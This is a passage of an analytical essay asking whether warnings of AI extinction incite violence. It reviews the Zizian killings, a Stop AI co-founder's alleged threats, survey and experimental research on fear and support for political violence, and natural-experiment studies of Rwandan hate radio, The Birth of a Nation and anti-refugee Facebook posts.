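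As of December 2026, no jury appears to have convicted anyone over any of these deaths, and LaSota is not known to face a charge over them. In February 2025, police in Maryland arrested her, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, who were living in box trucks on someone else's land. LaSota faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself. Blank's case shows how loosely the word "linked" can be used. His lawyer argued that he "should not be detained because of the company in which he was arrested", and he was released on bail a year after the arrest, according to Fortune (2026).

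### What were the killings about?

None of the four people whom members of the Zizians allegedly killed worked in AI, although Courthouse News has called the Zizians an "anti-AI group". Each killing had an apparent trigger unrelated to AI: an unpaid landlord, a family rift, a witness and a traffic stop. OpenAI's headquarters is within about an hour's drive of Vallejo, so distance doesn't explain the absence of AI workers among the victims.

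Since their arrests, the defendants have spoken mostly about the state. Zajko's handwritten court filings accuse the police and prosecutors of lying, and the authorities of threatening an innocent person with death to protect a "murderous" member of the border patrol. The Banner reported that LaSota described the case against her as a "genocide" against transgender people. The document police found on Moreno-Gama gave AI as a motive. The lack of a similar statement from these defendants is only weak evidence that AI did not motivate them, because they deny the charges and people who say they are innocent have no reason to offer a motive.

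The shootout in Vermont leaves the most room for doubt. News from the States reported that it was unclear what Youngblut was doing in the state. She and Bauckholt had told federal agents that they wanted to buy property, but they had been wearing tactical clothing, and police later found ammunition and night-vision equipment in their car. They might have had a target in mind, but nobody has produced evidence of one, and they could hardly have planned the traffic stop that led to the shooting.

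Concern about AI played a part in the background. It was one of the main interests of the community that LaSota moved to California to join, and without it some members might never have met. People who think they are defending all sentient life may also experience a rent dispute as persecution and feel entitled to fight back. But prosecutors don't allege anything like this, and a cause this remote, like the harbour where the group met Lind, explains very little.

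### Kirchner and Stop AI

Kirchner campaigned against AI companies. Before Stop AI, he had organised protests under the name "No AGI", including one outside OpenAI with PauseAI US in February 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people in all areas.) In July 2025, a press release from Stop AI (2025) named him as a co-founder and announced a peaceful protest under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" He was the organiser who had said on a podcast that a criminal record wouldn't matter if everyone was about to die.

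In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another leader of Stop AI. Fortune (2026) reported that this happened during an internal dispute in which Kirchner had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI said Hall had refused to give him access to funds. In a statement quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, the group also said that Kirchner's "volatile, erratic behavior" and his remarks renouncing nonviolence had made Hall fear that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

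Just before 4 a.m. on 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. That afternoon OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay inside. *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025), a repost of Wired's report, quotes an internal message saying that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". According to Techdirt, Wired also reported that the man might have tried to acquire weapons. Stop AI publicly named Kirchner the next day. In mid-April 2026 he was still missing, and he is not known to have attacked an AI company.

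Apart from the alleged assault, all of this concerns what Kirchner is supposed to have said or might have been about to do. None of these reports quotes a threat or identifies who heard one. OpenAI's information may have come from Stop AI, in which case the company's alert and the group's statement count as a single warning. OpenAI was sensible to lock its doors either way, but the lockdown is not evidence that Kirchner had planned an attack.

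Stop AI deserves some credit for naming its own co-founder when silence might have spared it a scandal, but its messages were less careful. Its response to the lockdown included the lines "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which one reader found inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked. In April 2026, after the firebombing of Altman's home, the group said that it had removed both Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter in 2025 and that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". That claim is hard to reconcile with Reichstadter's 2024 remark about putting bullets through developers' heads, unless it refers only to actions, and even then the alleged assault counts against it.

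### Did the ideas do it, or the break with the group?

In Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt presents Kirchner as radicalised by doomer rhetoric. His beliefs fit her account well. He thought AI companies were about to get everyone killed, and his colleagues feared for the safety of those companies' employees. Wynd Kaufmyn, another Stop AI organiser, said he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders".

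Her account fits the Zizians badly, because they would have had different enemies if fear of AI had motivated them. Critics can still make the broader argument that something in the rationalist community produces extremists. Five people connected with the Zizians face murder charges, which is a lot for such a small community. But all five come from the same circle of friends, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

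Others could reply that the trouble began when people left the wider community that had restrained them. The Zizians' history fits this explanation better. The attack on Lind came three years after the protest that completed their break with the rationalists. Bauckholt and Youngblut reportedly cut off their friends in 2023 and 2024, well before the shootout, which would have left few people outside the group who could talk them out of anything. But leaving a group can also protect people. One of the four protesters from 2019 claims to have broken with the Zizians in 2022, before the attack on Lind, and no report links that person to any of the killings.

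In Kirchner's case, by contrast, the alleged assault and the talk of dropping nonviolence came while he was still in Stop AI, so losing the group can't have caused them. Being cut off from his colleagues and his cause within days might have made him more dangerous afterwards, but nothing he is known to have done since supports that.

Even the Zizians' history may be only weak evidence that exclusion makes violence more likely. CFAR shut LaSota out because its staff already found her alarming. Communities tend to push out people who worry them, and some of those people would have become violent anyway. Neither case includes a comparison with similar people who were allowed to stay.

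Mental illness could also have led to both the break and the violence. In March 2026 LaSota's lawyer asked for an evaluation of her fitness for trial, saying that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused a judge of belonging to a crime ring, Courthouse News reported. But such evaluations concern a defendant's current fitness. LaSota had been in jail for a year by then, and Dao for longer, so doubts about their fitness are weak evidence of their state of mind at the time of the killings. No diagnosis of Kirchner is public, and the colleagues who called him "erratic" had just fallen out with him.

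In both cases, insiders raised the alarm before outsiders did. The rationalists' warnings about the Zizians probably made it harder for LaSota to recruit at their events, but the group stayed together and had a new grievance. Stop AI warned of a specific danger to specific people, who could take precautions. No one can say whether that warning prevented an attack without knowing whether Kirchner intended one. Removing Kirchner protected the other members, one of whom he had allegedly just assaulted. He then disappeared, and his former colleagues could no longer calm him down or monitor him.

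## Do frightening messages make people more willing to support violence?

The Zizians and Sam Kirchner are too few to show how warnings of extinction affect the millions of people who hear them. Surveys and experiments can cover thousands of people, which makes them better tests of the first part of the critics' claim, that doom messages raise support for violence. The results so far are suggestive at best. People who fear technology are more likely than others to say that political violence is justified, and violent metaphors can make aggressive people more accepting of it. But neither side seems to have a study in which researchers showed people a warning of extinction and then asked them about violence.

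### Fear of technology

The most direct evidence is a 2026 article in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*. It reports a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. Jordyn Abrams quoted this finding in her November article for GNET.

In survey research, "robust" usually means that a link remains after researchers adjust for other differences between people, such as age, education and party. A robust link can still be small. If 4% of fearful people and 3% of everyone else supported violence, a big enough survey could show a robust link even though 96% of fearful people did not support violence.

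"Technological fear" could also include fears about things other than extinction. YouGov found that 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy and 76% about government surveillance. About half as many were concerned that a technology could end the human race, and only 14% were very concerned about that.

Fears about AI are just as varied. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) describes Chapman University's annual ranking of Americans' fears, in which AI reached the top ten for the first time. Fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third, and fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh. Fears that it would damage the environment, cause job losses and harm personal relationships ranked lower, but still in roughly the top 25.

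An association between general fear of technology and support for violence could therefore come mostly from people who worry about surveillance. Someone who believes the government uses technology to spy on him has a grievance against the state that doesn't depend on warnings about superhuman AI. To implicate doom messaging, researchers would have to separate fear of extinction from other fears about technology and show that it is independently associated with support for violence.

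### Which comes first?

Even if people who fear extinction from AI were more willing to support violence, that would not show that the fear came first. Researchers who surveyed Americans' attitudes to technology wrote in DC Journal that some people are pessimistic about technology, democracy and other people all at once. Loneliness and anti-establishment attitudes also helped predict a negative view of technology. A lonely man who distrusts everyone in power might fear AI and approve of violence, but he might approve of violence just as much if he had never heard of AI.

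The hostility could also cause the fear. Someone who already detests technology billionaires will find it easier to believe that their products will kill everyone. In that case, warnings of extinction would mostly give angry people another reason to be angry.

Researchers could interview the same people several times to see whether fear of AI or support for violence rises first. If fear rose before support for violence did, that would favour the critics, though it wouldn't prove them right.

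### Fear or resentment?

Research on other causes suggests that fear is a weaker predictor of support for violence than resentment. *Who Supports Political Violence?* (Armaly and Enders) compared many psychological and political traits and found that the strongest predictors were a sense of being a victim, authoritarianism, populism and white identity. Anxiety and feelings of powerlessness were also somewhat linked to support for violence, but less strongly. *How Emotional Traits and Practices Lead to Support* (Anastasio, Perliger and Shortland, 2023) surveyed 1,202 people and found that aspects of both anger and anxiety were associated with greater support for violence.

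Hatred of particular groups is also strongly linked to support for political violence and to willingness to take part in it. In *Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States*, the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention reported these links for all seven kinds of hostility they examined, including racism, antisemitism and hostile sexism.

Some beliefs about threats are strongly linked to support for violence. PsyPost's *Beliefs about demographic replacement strongly linked to support for political violence* describes one, the belief that newcomers are displacing the country's existing population. Dolan (2023), in *Fear of social change and political illiberalism mediate populism's link to support*, reported on a survey in which worry about social change helped explain why populists were more open to violence. Psychologists call support for violence that people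 see as protecting their group from a threat "defensive extremism", and Jonas Kunst, Milan Obaidi and colleagues have studied it in 58 countries.

Like beliefs about replacement, warnings of human extinction describe a threat to one's group, in this case all of humanity. But beliefs about replacement also identify a rival group of people to resent, while the villain in warnings about AI is usually a machine. If resentment matters more than fear, critics should worry more about messages calling AI executives murderers than about warnings that everyone may die, even if the warnings are more frightening.

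Surveys about individual public figures give some idea of what naming an enemy might do. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) describes one in which researchers asked people to name the person doing the most harm to America, then asked about aggression against that person. In *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, Zilinsky reports that nearly 20% of people supported sharing the location of the political figure they had in mind, but far fewer supported physical harm.

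Neither survey compared people who had been asked to name an enemy with people who hadn't, so the surveys can't show that blame causes aggression. They do suggest that doom messaging might first make people more tolerant of acts less extreme than murder. For example, a message blaming an AI executive could make readers more accepting of somebody publishing his address without making them any less opposed to killing him. That would still matter for his safety, because an attacker needs to know where to find him.

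### Experiments with violent language

Unlike these surveys, an experiment can test whether a message changes people's answers, because chance decides who sees it. If those who saw it then answer differently from those who didn't, the message is probably the reason.

The best-known study of violent political language is Nathan Kalmoe's *Fueling the Fire* (2014), which reports three experiments, two of them with nationally representative samples. Before the 2010 midterm elections, Kalmoe, a political scientist, showed people one of two versions of the same political advertisements. The versions differed only in whether they used mild violent metaphors, such as a candidate "fighting" for voters instead of working for them. He then asked people whether they supported violence against political authorities. In all three experiments, the metaphors increased support for violence among people with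 aggressive personalities, especially among young adults.

This is some of the best evidence for the critics' claim about wording, because Kalmoe kept the political message the same and changed only the language. It also supports Nirit Weiss-Blatt's narrower argument that rhetoric affects a susceptible minority. But the finding isn't specific to doom messaging, since politicians of every party promise to fight for their voters. Campaigners lose very little by dropping fighting metaphors, so it would be sensible to avoid them even if the effect is small.

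Kalmoe's result doesn't necessarily apply to calm predictions of disaster, in which the violence is literal and the listener is meant to prevent it. People might respond to those quite differently.

Other experiments suggest that brief exposure to a message seldom changes people's views on violence by much. In 2022, Michael Wolfowicz, Badi Hasisi and David Weisburd reviewed studies of media and radicalisation for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes systematic reviews. When they combined the experiments, the average effect was small and might have been zero, though it was somewhat larger for people with aggressive personalities. Surveys found a stronger relationship between seeing radical material online and holding radical opinions.

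The contrast makes sense if people with radical opinions go looking for radical material. *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports that people who used social media or right-leaning news were more supportive of political violence. Here too, the sources may have changed their users' opinions, or people who already approved of violence may have preferred those sources.

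The small experimental effects don't show that years of exposure are harmless. Reading one text in a laboratory is very different from spending two years as a teenager watching videos about the end of the world and talking to people who believe it is coming. Researchers can't assign anyone to such long exposure, so experiments may miss the kind that matters most.

Young people may respond more strongly than others. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?* reanalyzed surveys and experiments from 1995 to 2025, using machine learning to look for patterns. In many recent surveys, particularly American ones, young adults were the group most likely to support political violence. They were also by far the most affected group in two experiments, an American one intended to reduce support for violence and an Indian one intended to increase it. If the same is true of messages about AI, young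 people would be most at risk from careless rhetoric and would also benefit most from explicit arguments against violence.

### Does it help to offer a remedy?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential model of how people respond to them. According to the model, a listener first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect him. He ignores the message unless the threat worries him, in which case he considers whether the recommended response would work and whether he could carry it out. A smoker who thinks he can quit, and that quitting will protect him, tries to control the danger by quitting. One who thinks he can't quit, or that quitting won't protect him, tries to control his fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warnings are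 exaggerated.

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was larger when the messages also told people that the recommended action would work and that they could do it. The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, but in these studies backfiring meant failing to produce the intended behaviour, not making people violent.

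If Witte's model applies to AI, most people who are frightened and see no remedy should turn away from the subject rather than attack anyone. That would fit Jain's survey, in which a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their leading concerns, though they may just not have thought about it much. But the model also implies that a frightening message might push someone towards violence in the rare case where he thinks an attack would work and that he could carry it out.

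This is a reason for speakers to describe the lawful remedy in detail and explain why an attack would not help. "Call your representative and ask for a treaty" gives a frightened person something to do. But a treaty is a weaker remedy than quitting smoking because no single listener can bring it about. If a campaigner tells people that one phone call will save the world, some of them will notice the exaggeration.

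Research on anger supports the same conclusion. *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*, a PsyPost article, describes a survey about political anger. Among people who felt that public officials didn't care about their opinions, those who were angrier were more supportive of sending threatening messages to party leaders and using violence to express disagreement with the government. *Life events and change in support for political violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, found that people who said "I gave up on politics" were more likely to have become more supportive of violence over the previous year, while those whose finances had improved were more likely to have become less supportive.

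These are also correlations, and someone may give up on politics because he has come to think that only violence works. Still, they make it plausible that a message's effect depends on whether the listener thinks anyone in power is paying attention. If so, telling people that AI companies have captured the government could be more dangerous than telling them AI might kill them. But the claim about the government might be true. A campaigner who believes it has the same problem as one who believes AI might cause extinction, because he can't honestly promise people that the system will respond.

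### An experiment on extinction warnings

Researchers writing in DC Journal ran an experiment that comes close to testing the critics' claim. They asked 1,350 people to evaluate pairs of contrasting arguments for and against AI, to learn which were persuasive. To test the claim, researchers would also have to ask about violence and assign people to different warnings.

A useful experiment might have five groups. One would read something dull about AI, and another a calm warning that AI is likely to kill everyone. The other three would read the same warning with one change each: violent metaphors, an accusation against a named executive, or an explanation of how a treaty could prevent the disaster. Researchers would ask everyone whether they would support specific acts, such as posting an executive's address, damaging an empty data centre or hurting someone. Comparing the first two groups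 would show the effect of the warning itself, and comparing the second group with each of the other three would show the effects of violent language, blame and a remedy.

Such a study would have to be large, because so few people support serious violence. Suppose 3% of those who read the dull text say an attack on an AI executive would be justified, and the warning raises this to 4%. Researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 1,350 people split between two groups, the smallest increase they could reliably detect would be about a doubling, from 3% to 6%.

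An average rise of one percentage point might also come from a large effect on a few people. If the warning raised support by ten points among the most aggressive tenth of readers and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by one point. Researchers could look for this by measuring aggression beforehand, as Kalmoe did. If support in the aggressive group rose from 10% to 20%, they would need only about 200 aggressive people to read each text. To find enough of them for two texts, they would have to screen about 4,000 people, far fewer than the 10,600 they would need if they looked only at the average.

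Even a perfect study would leave much of the dispute open. If the warning raised support for violence and the explanation of a treaty cancelled the effect, campaigners would know how to make their messages safer. If the warning had no effect on anyone in the study, critics would have to stop claiming that doom messaging makes the public more tolerant of violence, but they could still worry that it might lead one listener in millions to commit it.

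### How many people really support violence?

All this research relies on surveys, which have often overstated how many people support violence. Earlier polls had found that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported politically motivated violence, yet such violence made up only a little more than 1% of violent hate crimes. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people and traced much of the gap to vague questions and inattentive respondents. When they asked clearer questions and accounted for inattention, they estimated support for partisan violence at about 3%, compared with a typical earlier estimate of 18.5%.

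Vague wording in survey questions can greatly increase measured support for violence. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026) reports that 20% of Americans agreed in January 2026 that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. That statement could refer to a riot, a revolution or resistance to a foreign invader. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) reports that less than 1% approved when asked about specific acts, such as murdering someone from the other party.

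Asking about many possible aims also raises the share of people counted as supporting violence. Pear's 2026 article *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* used a 2022 survey of 8,620 people and counted everyone who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political objectives. That included 35.3% to 49.5% of Republicans and 24.7% to 26.7% of Democrats, depending on how strongly they identified with their party. Pear points out that the difference between the parties depends on which objectives the researchers chose. The parties did not differ significantly in people's own willingness to threaten, injure or kill somebody for political purposes, and fewer than 3% were very or completely willing.

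| What researchers asked about | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Violence usually or always justified for at least one of 17 aims | About 25% to 50%, depending on party | Pear |
| Patriots may have to resort to violence | 20% | PRRI |
| Sharing the location of a political figure they think harmful | Nearly 20% | Zilinsky |
| Own willingness to threaten, injure or kill for political purposes | Under 3% | Pear |
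| Acts such as murdering someone from the other party | Under 1% | Polarization Research Lab |

If even 1% of American adults supported violence, that would be about 2.6 million people, far more than ever attack anyone. This gap fits McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between opinion and action.

Survey questions about using force to stop AI could be especially confusing. *Do Americans really support political violence?*, from Ohio State University's IDEA, describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people to explain their answers. Many had taken phrases like "use of force" to mean legal action, removing a president or non-violent use of the military. Someone who agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that governments should enforce a treaty, if necessary by bombing an illegal data centre, might well say that force is justified to stop dangerous AI. A careless pollster would count that person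 as a supporter of terrorism, although they may think that only governments have the right to use force. Pollsters could avoid this by specifying who is using force and against whom.

Inattentive respondents can also make fear and support for violence appear linked when they are not. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 900 pay attention and 100 pick at random from the five answers to each question. Among the attentive people, 20% are very afraid of AI and 3% support violence, with no connection between the two. Two of the five answers count as being very afraid on one question and as supporting violence on the other, so on average 40% of the people answering at random fall into each category.

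| | Very afraid of AI | Not very afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive people | 180 | 720 |
| People answering at random | 40 | 60 |
| Attentive supporters of violence | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Apparent supporters answering at random | 16 | 24 |
| Share who appear to support violence | 9.7% | 5.8% |

Frightened people now look about 1.7 times as likely as others to support violence, although fear made no difference among respondents who paid attention. The whole gap comes from people who answered at random, because they were more likely than the rest to choose the rarer answer to each question. Westwood and colleagues found that inattention made the links between support for violence and its known predictors look about four times as strong as they were.

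If 75% of the attentive people were afraid, and everything else stayed the same, the bias would reverse, and frightened people would appear only about half as likely as others to support violence. So careless answers could exaggerate a link with a rare fear, such as near-certainty about extinction, and hide a link with a common one, such as concern about misinformation. Anyone relying on the association reported in *Terrorism and Political Violence* needs to know how the researchers dealt with careless answers.

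### Support for violence fell as AI became a bigger worry

National surveys so far show Americans becoming less accepting of violence. If warnings about AI were making large numbers of them more accepting of it, one might expect the surveys to show an increase. Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, reported that American support for political violence fell before the 2026 midterm elections, and that willingness to hurt people fell across the ideological spectrum. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, which have surveyed Americans on the subject since 2022, also found a decrease in mid-2026, according to the summary of their research in *Political Violence*.

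Earlier surveys show no steady rise either. PsyPost's *Study finds decline in support for political violence in the United States* reports that support fell between 2022 and 2023, although more people expected to be armed in a situation where they thought violence was justified. Support changed little or not at all from 2023 to 2024, according to the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans' views on political violence* (2026) reports that support remained largely stable from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with small increases in the share who thought violence was justified in at least some circumstances.

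Over the same years, AI went from a specialist subject to one of the country's main worries. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. The Chapman survey that put AI in the top ten fears took place in spring 2026.

This makes it hard to believe that fear of AI has caused a large, general increase in support for violence. But the two trends match less closely than they seem to. In *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that overall views of AI held steady between its survey ending in March 2026 and its survey that summer, while opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. Fear of extinction didn't reach both parties in Washington until September. The UC Davis survey took place before that, so it can't show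 how people reacted to it.

Other political changes also affect the national figures. PRRI found that Republicans had become much less likely to think violence might be necessary since Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024, while agreement among Democrats was still low but had risen slightly in the past year. People tend to be more patient with a system when their own side is in charge. A large fall among Republicans for that reason could easily hide a small rise among people frightened of AI.

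The same figures show that liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives have not, and that Democrats' support for violence has recently risen a little. This is weak evidence that fear of AI leads to violence, because Trump's return to power is a much simpler explanation for the rise, and Democrats might have become just as angry in a country without AI.

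Support for violence in small groups can also move against the national trend. *What the No Kings Day protest reveals about support for political violence*, from Brookings, describes research on people who took part in mass protests against Trump. The protests were overwhelmingly peaceful, but support for political violence among participants grew during his second term, at least until the October 2025 protest. Something similar could be happening among people who campaign against AI, and only a survey of them would show it.

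Even a substantial effect on people who believe in AI doom would be hard to detect in a national survey. Suppose that warnings raised support for violence by five percentage points among the 17% of adults who told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. That would add about two million supporters of violence but raise the national figure by only 0.85 points. If about a quarter of people support violence by a survey's measure, the margin of error with 8,000 respondents is roughly one point in either direction, so the survey would probably miss the change even if nothing else had affected support that year.

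Averages also hide how much individuals change. *Life events and change in support for political violence* reports that among people UC Davis researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2023, support for violence fell for 19.9%, rose for 14.2% and stayed the same for 65.9%. Some of those changes must be noise, since people don't always answer the same question the same way. But if even half of the increases were real, millions of Americans became more accepting of violence in a year when the country as a whole became less so. Nobody knows how many of them had heard that AI might kill everyone, or whether hearing it affected their views.

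## Have mass messages been shown to cause violence in other cases?

Natural experiments can test a message's effect on actual attacks by comparing places it happened to reach with places it missed. Economists have used this method to study a radio station in Rwanda, a silent film in the United States and anti-refugee Facebook posts in Germany, and in each case the evidence suggests that the message led to violence. But all three stirred up hatred of a minority, which doom messaging rarely does. Movements that warned of a grave harm and mostly rejected violence are a closer comparison to AI safety.

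### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, Hutu extremists took over Rwanda's government and began a genocide in which they and their followers killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, the country's most popular radio station, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them.

In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many people joined the killing because of RTLM. The station's founders probably put their transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience, so simply comparing places with good and bad reception would not have isolated the effect of the broadcasts. But Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge could block the signal to one village and not its neighbour. Yanagizawa-Drott used topographic maps and radio-engineering software to predict reception in 1,065 villages, then compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative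 district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. Whether a ridge blocks a village's signal is close to random, so any remaining difference in violence probably came from the broadcasts.

He measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. Full reception raised that number by 62% to 69% compared with no reception. (The model's estimates are in logarithms, and convert as e^0.484 ≈ 1.62 and e^0.526 ≈ 1.69.) Most villages had poor reception, so the effect on the whole country was smaller. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

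The station accounted for about 22,000 of the 77,000 prosecutions of organised militia members. Of those 22,000, 6,000 came from reception in the village itself and 16,000 from reception in neighbouring villages, apparently because listeners went out and recruited others in person. There was no sign of this spillover among ordinary civilians, and the evidence for a direct effect on them was weaker.

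Yanagizawa-Drott also checked whether any radio station would have had the same effect. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme government station, made no detectable difference to the number of prosecutions.

The main challenge to this study is that radio reception does not show who listened. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning 2018) argues that people without a signal at home could still hear the station, since they listened in bars, at markets and probably in hillside fields. One militia member used to sit on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climb down and tell people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, although by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had reception.

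Danning then tested whether radio reception helped to predict violence. He fitted the model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to guess which of any two villages in the remaining quarter had more prosecutions. The model was right 64.4% of the time with radio reception included and 64.5% of the time without it.

This is a good reason to distrust the precise figure of 10%, but a weaker reason to doubt that the broadcasts had any effect. A modest cause may barely improve a prediction when a village's size and location matter far more. And if villagers behind a ridge often heard the station anyway, comparing them with their neighbours would tend to understate its influence, unless the errors about who heard it varied systematically with the terrain. Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably contributed to some killings. FIRE, the free-speech organisation that employed him, titled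 its announcement *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, which goes further than his article does.

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed perpetrators and reached a similar view. His article *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) rejects the popular belief that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide and finds that its broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. According to Danning, most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed had joined because someone local mobilised them, and the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's average effect can't disprove Straus's account. The two researchers' findings fit together quite well, since a station responsible for a tenth of the perpetrators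 was not the main cause, and much of its influence seems to have passed through local recruiters.

### A film that helped to revive the Klan

The 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* portrayed Black men as sexual predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who rescued white women from them. About 10 million Americans saw it in its first two years. The film needed an orchestra and special equipment, so it toured the country for nearly five years, arriving in some counties long before others and never reaching many at all.

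Ang (2023) found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film *The Birth of a Nation* came to a county. In the month after it arrived, lynchings were about four times as common as usual. They had been rare before then, with only two in the previous six months across the more than 600 counties that showed the film. *Mickey*, a hugely popular comedy from 1918, had no such effect, so a crowded cinema was not enough to cause violence.

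These results rest on very few events. Ang estimates that the film raised the chance of a lynching by 0.0011 per county per week. Over a five-week "month" in 621 counties, that comes to

0.0011 × 5 × 621 ≈ 3.4 extra lynchings.

Only 15 of the counties had a lynching or a riot in the following year. If the film had no effect, the chance of a jump at least as large as the one observed was 6% for lynchings and 30% for riots, by the usual test. Ang also repeated the analysis with 500 sets of false arrival dates for the film. Only two sets produced a bigger jump in lynchings than the real dates did, but 37 produced a bigger jump in riots. The evidence that the film had an effect is therefore fairly strong for lynchings and much weaker for riots.

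The film's slower effect on the Klan may have mattered more. The original Klan had dissolved decades before William Simmons founded a new one in Georgia in 1915. He placed recruitment advertisements next to the film's showtimes and marched his followers to the Atlanta premiere. Within a decade his Klan had more than 4 million members. Ang compared counties that did and did not have a cinema the year before the film's release, since this affected whether the tour could stop there. He concluded that a showing raised a county's chance of having a Klan chapter by 1930 by more than 60 percentage points, at least in counties where having a cinema determined whether the film was shown. In Kansas, where the governor banned the film, having an early cinema made no difference to the Klan's later presence. Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, collected their own records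 of the screenings and found that the film also changed public discourse.

The director denied wanting to inflame racial tensions and said he never expected his film to revive the Klan. If he was sincere, the case supports Amman and Meloy's view that a speaker can contribute to violence without intending it. But the film celebrated vigilantes, so it is weak evidence about speakers who tell people not to attack anyone.

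### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them became common. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) studied 3,335 incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. It measured anti-refugee feeling online by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party that let users post there freely.

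In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose most in places where a large share of people used the AfD's page. If two cities differed by a typical amount in their use of the page, the gap between their attack rates was wider in a week with many posts than in a week with few, by about 35% of the average attack rate. AfD posts about Muslims, Jews or the European Union had no clear link to attacks on refugees.

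This pattern might only mean that towns with angrier residents have both more AfD users and more violence. So Müller and Schwarz looked at periods when people lost access to Facebook. Attacks were about 70% less frequent than average during 313 severe local internet outages, and about 40% less frequent in eight weeks when Facebook had serious problems. The link between posts and attacks disappeared during both kinds of disruption.

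The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A typical municipality had an attack about once every 150 weeks, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally produce only about two. The Facebook outages are better evidence because they affected the whole country and covered a period when about 240 attacks would be expected. But there were only eight outages, and something else might have been unusual about those weeks. Müller and Schwarz also tried 500 sets of randomly chosen outages of each kind. About 97% of the random internet sets and 95% of the random Facebook sets gave weaker statistical results than the real outages, which is suggestive but not overwhelming.

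Müller and Schwarz say that social media spreads hatred that has other sources and does not create it "out of thin air". In the 2020 version of the paper, they add that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports. An outage also stops everything else people do on Facebook, such as arranging to meet. The study is therefore better evidence that the platform helped to spread violence than that any particular wording did.

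### What did those messages contain?

| Message | Contempt for a group | Approval of violence | Local organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLM | Called Tutsis cockroaches | Urged killing and promised impunity | Government-backed militias in the villages |
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Portrayed Black men as predators | Celebrated vigilantes | A new Klan that recruited around screenings |
| Posts on the AfD's page | Often hostile to refugees | Varied, with few rules against hateful comments | Not measured |
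| Doom messaging | Usually absent, though some speakers call AI executives murderers | Leading speakers reject it | Campaign groups, mostly lawful |

This table makes the comparison look more favourable to doom messaging than it is, because RTLM and the film, like doom messaging, also told people that they were in mortal danger. RTLM claimed that Tutsis were about to take over and that killing them was self-defence. The film quotes President Woodrow Wilson describing the first Klan as acting out of "a mere instinct of self-preservation". None of the three studies can show how much violence the claim of mortal danger would have caused without the contempt and the approval of killing.

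RTLM's listeners also had practical reasons to join in that nobody offers to a person frightened of AI. The government let killers keep what they looted, and militias murdered thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A listener who learned this from the radio might have joined a massacre out of greed or fear for his own life, without believing the propaganda. Lynch mobs in the American South could also usually expect to escape punishment, whereas anyone who attacks an AI executive can expect a long prison sentence.

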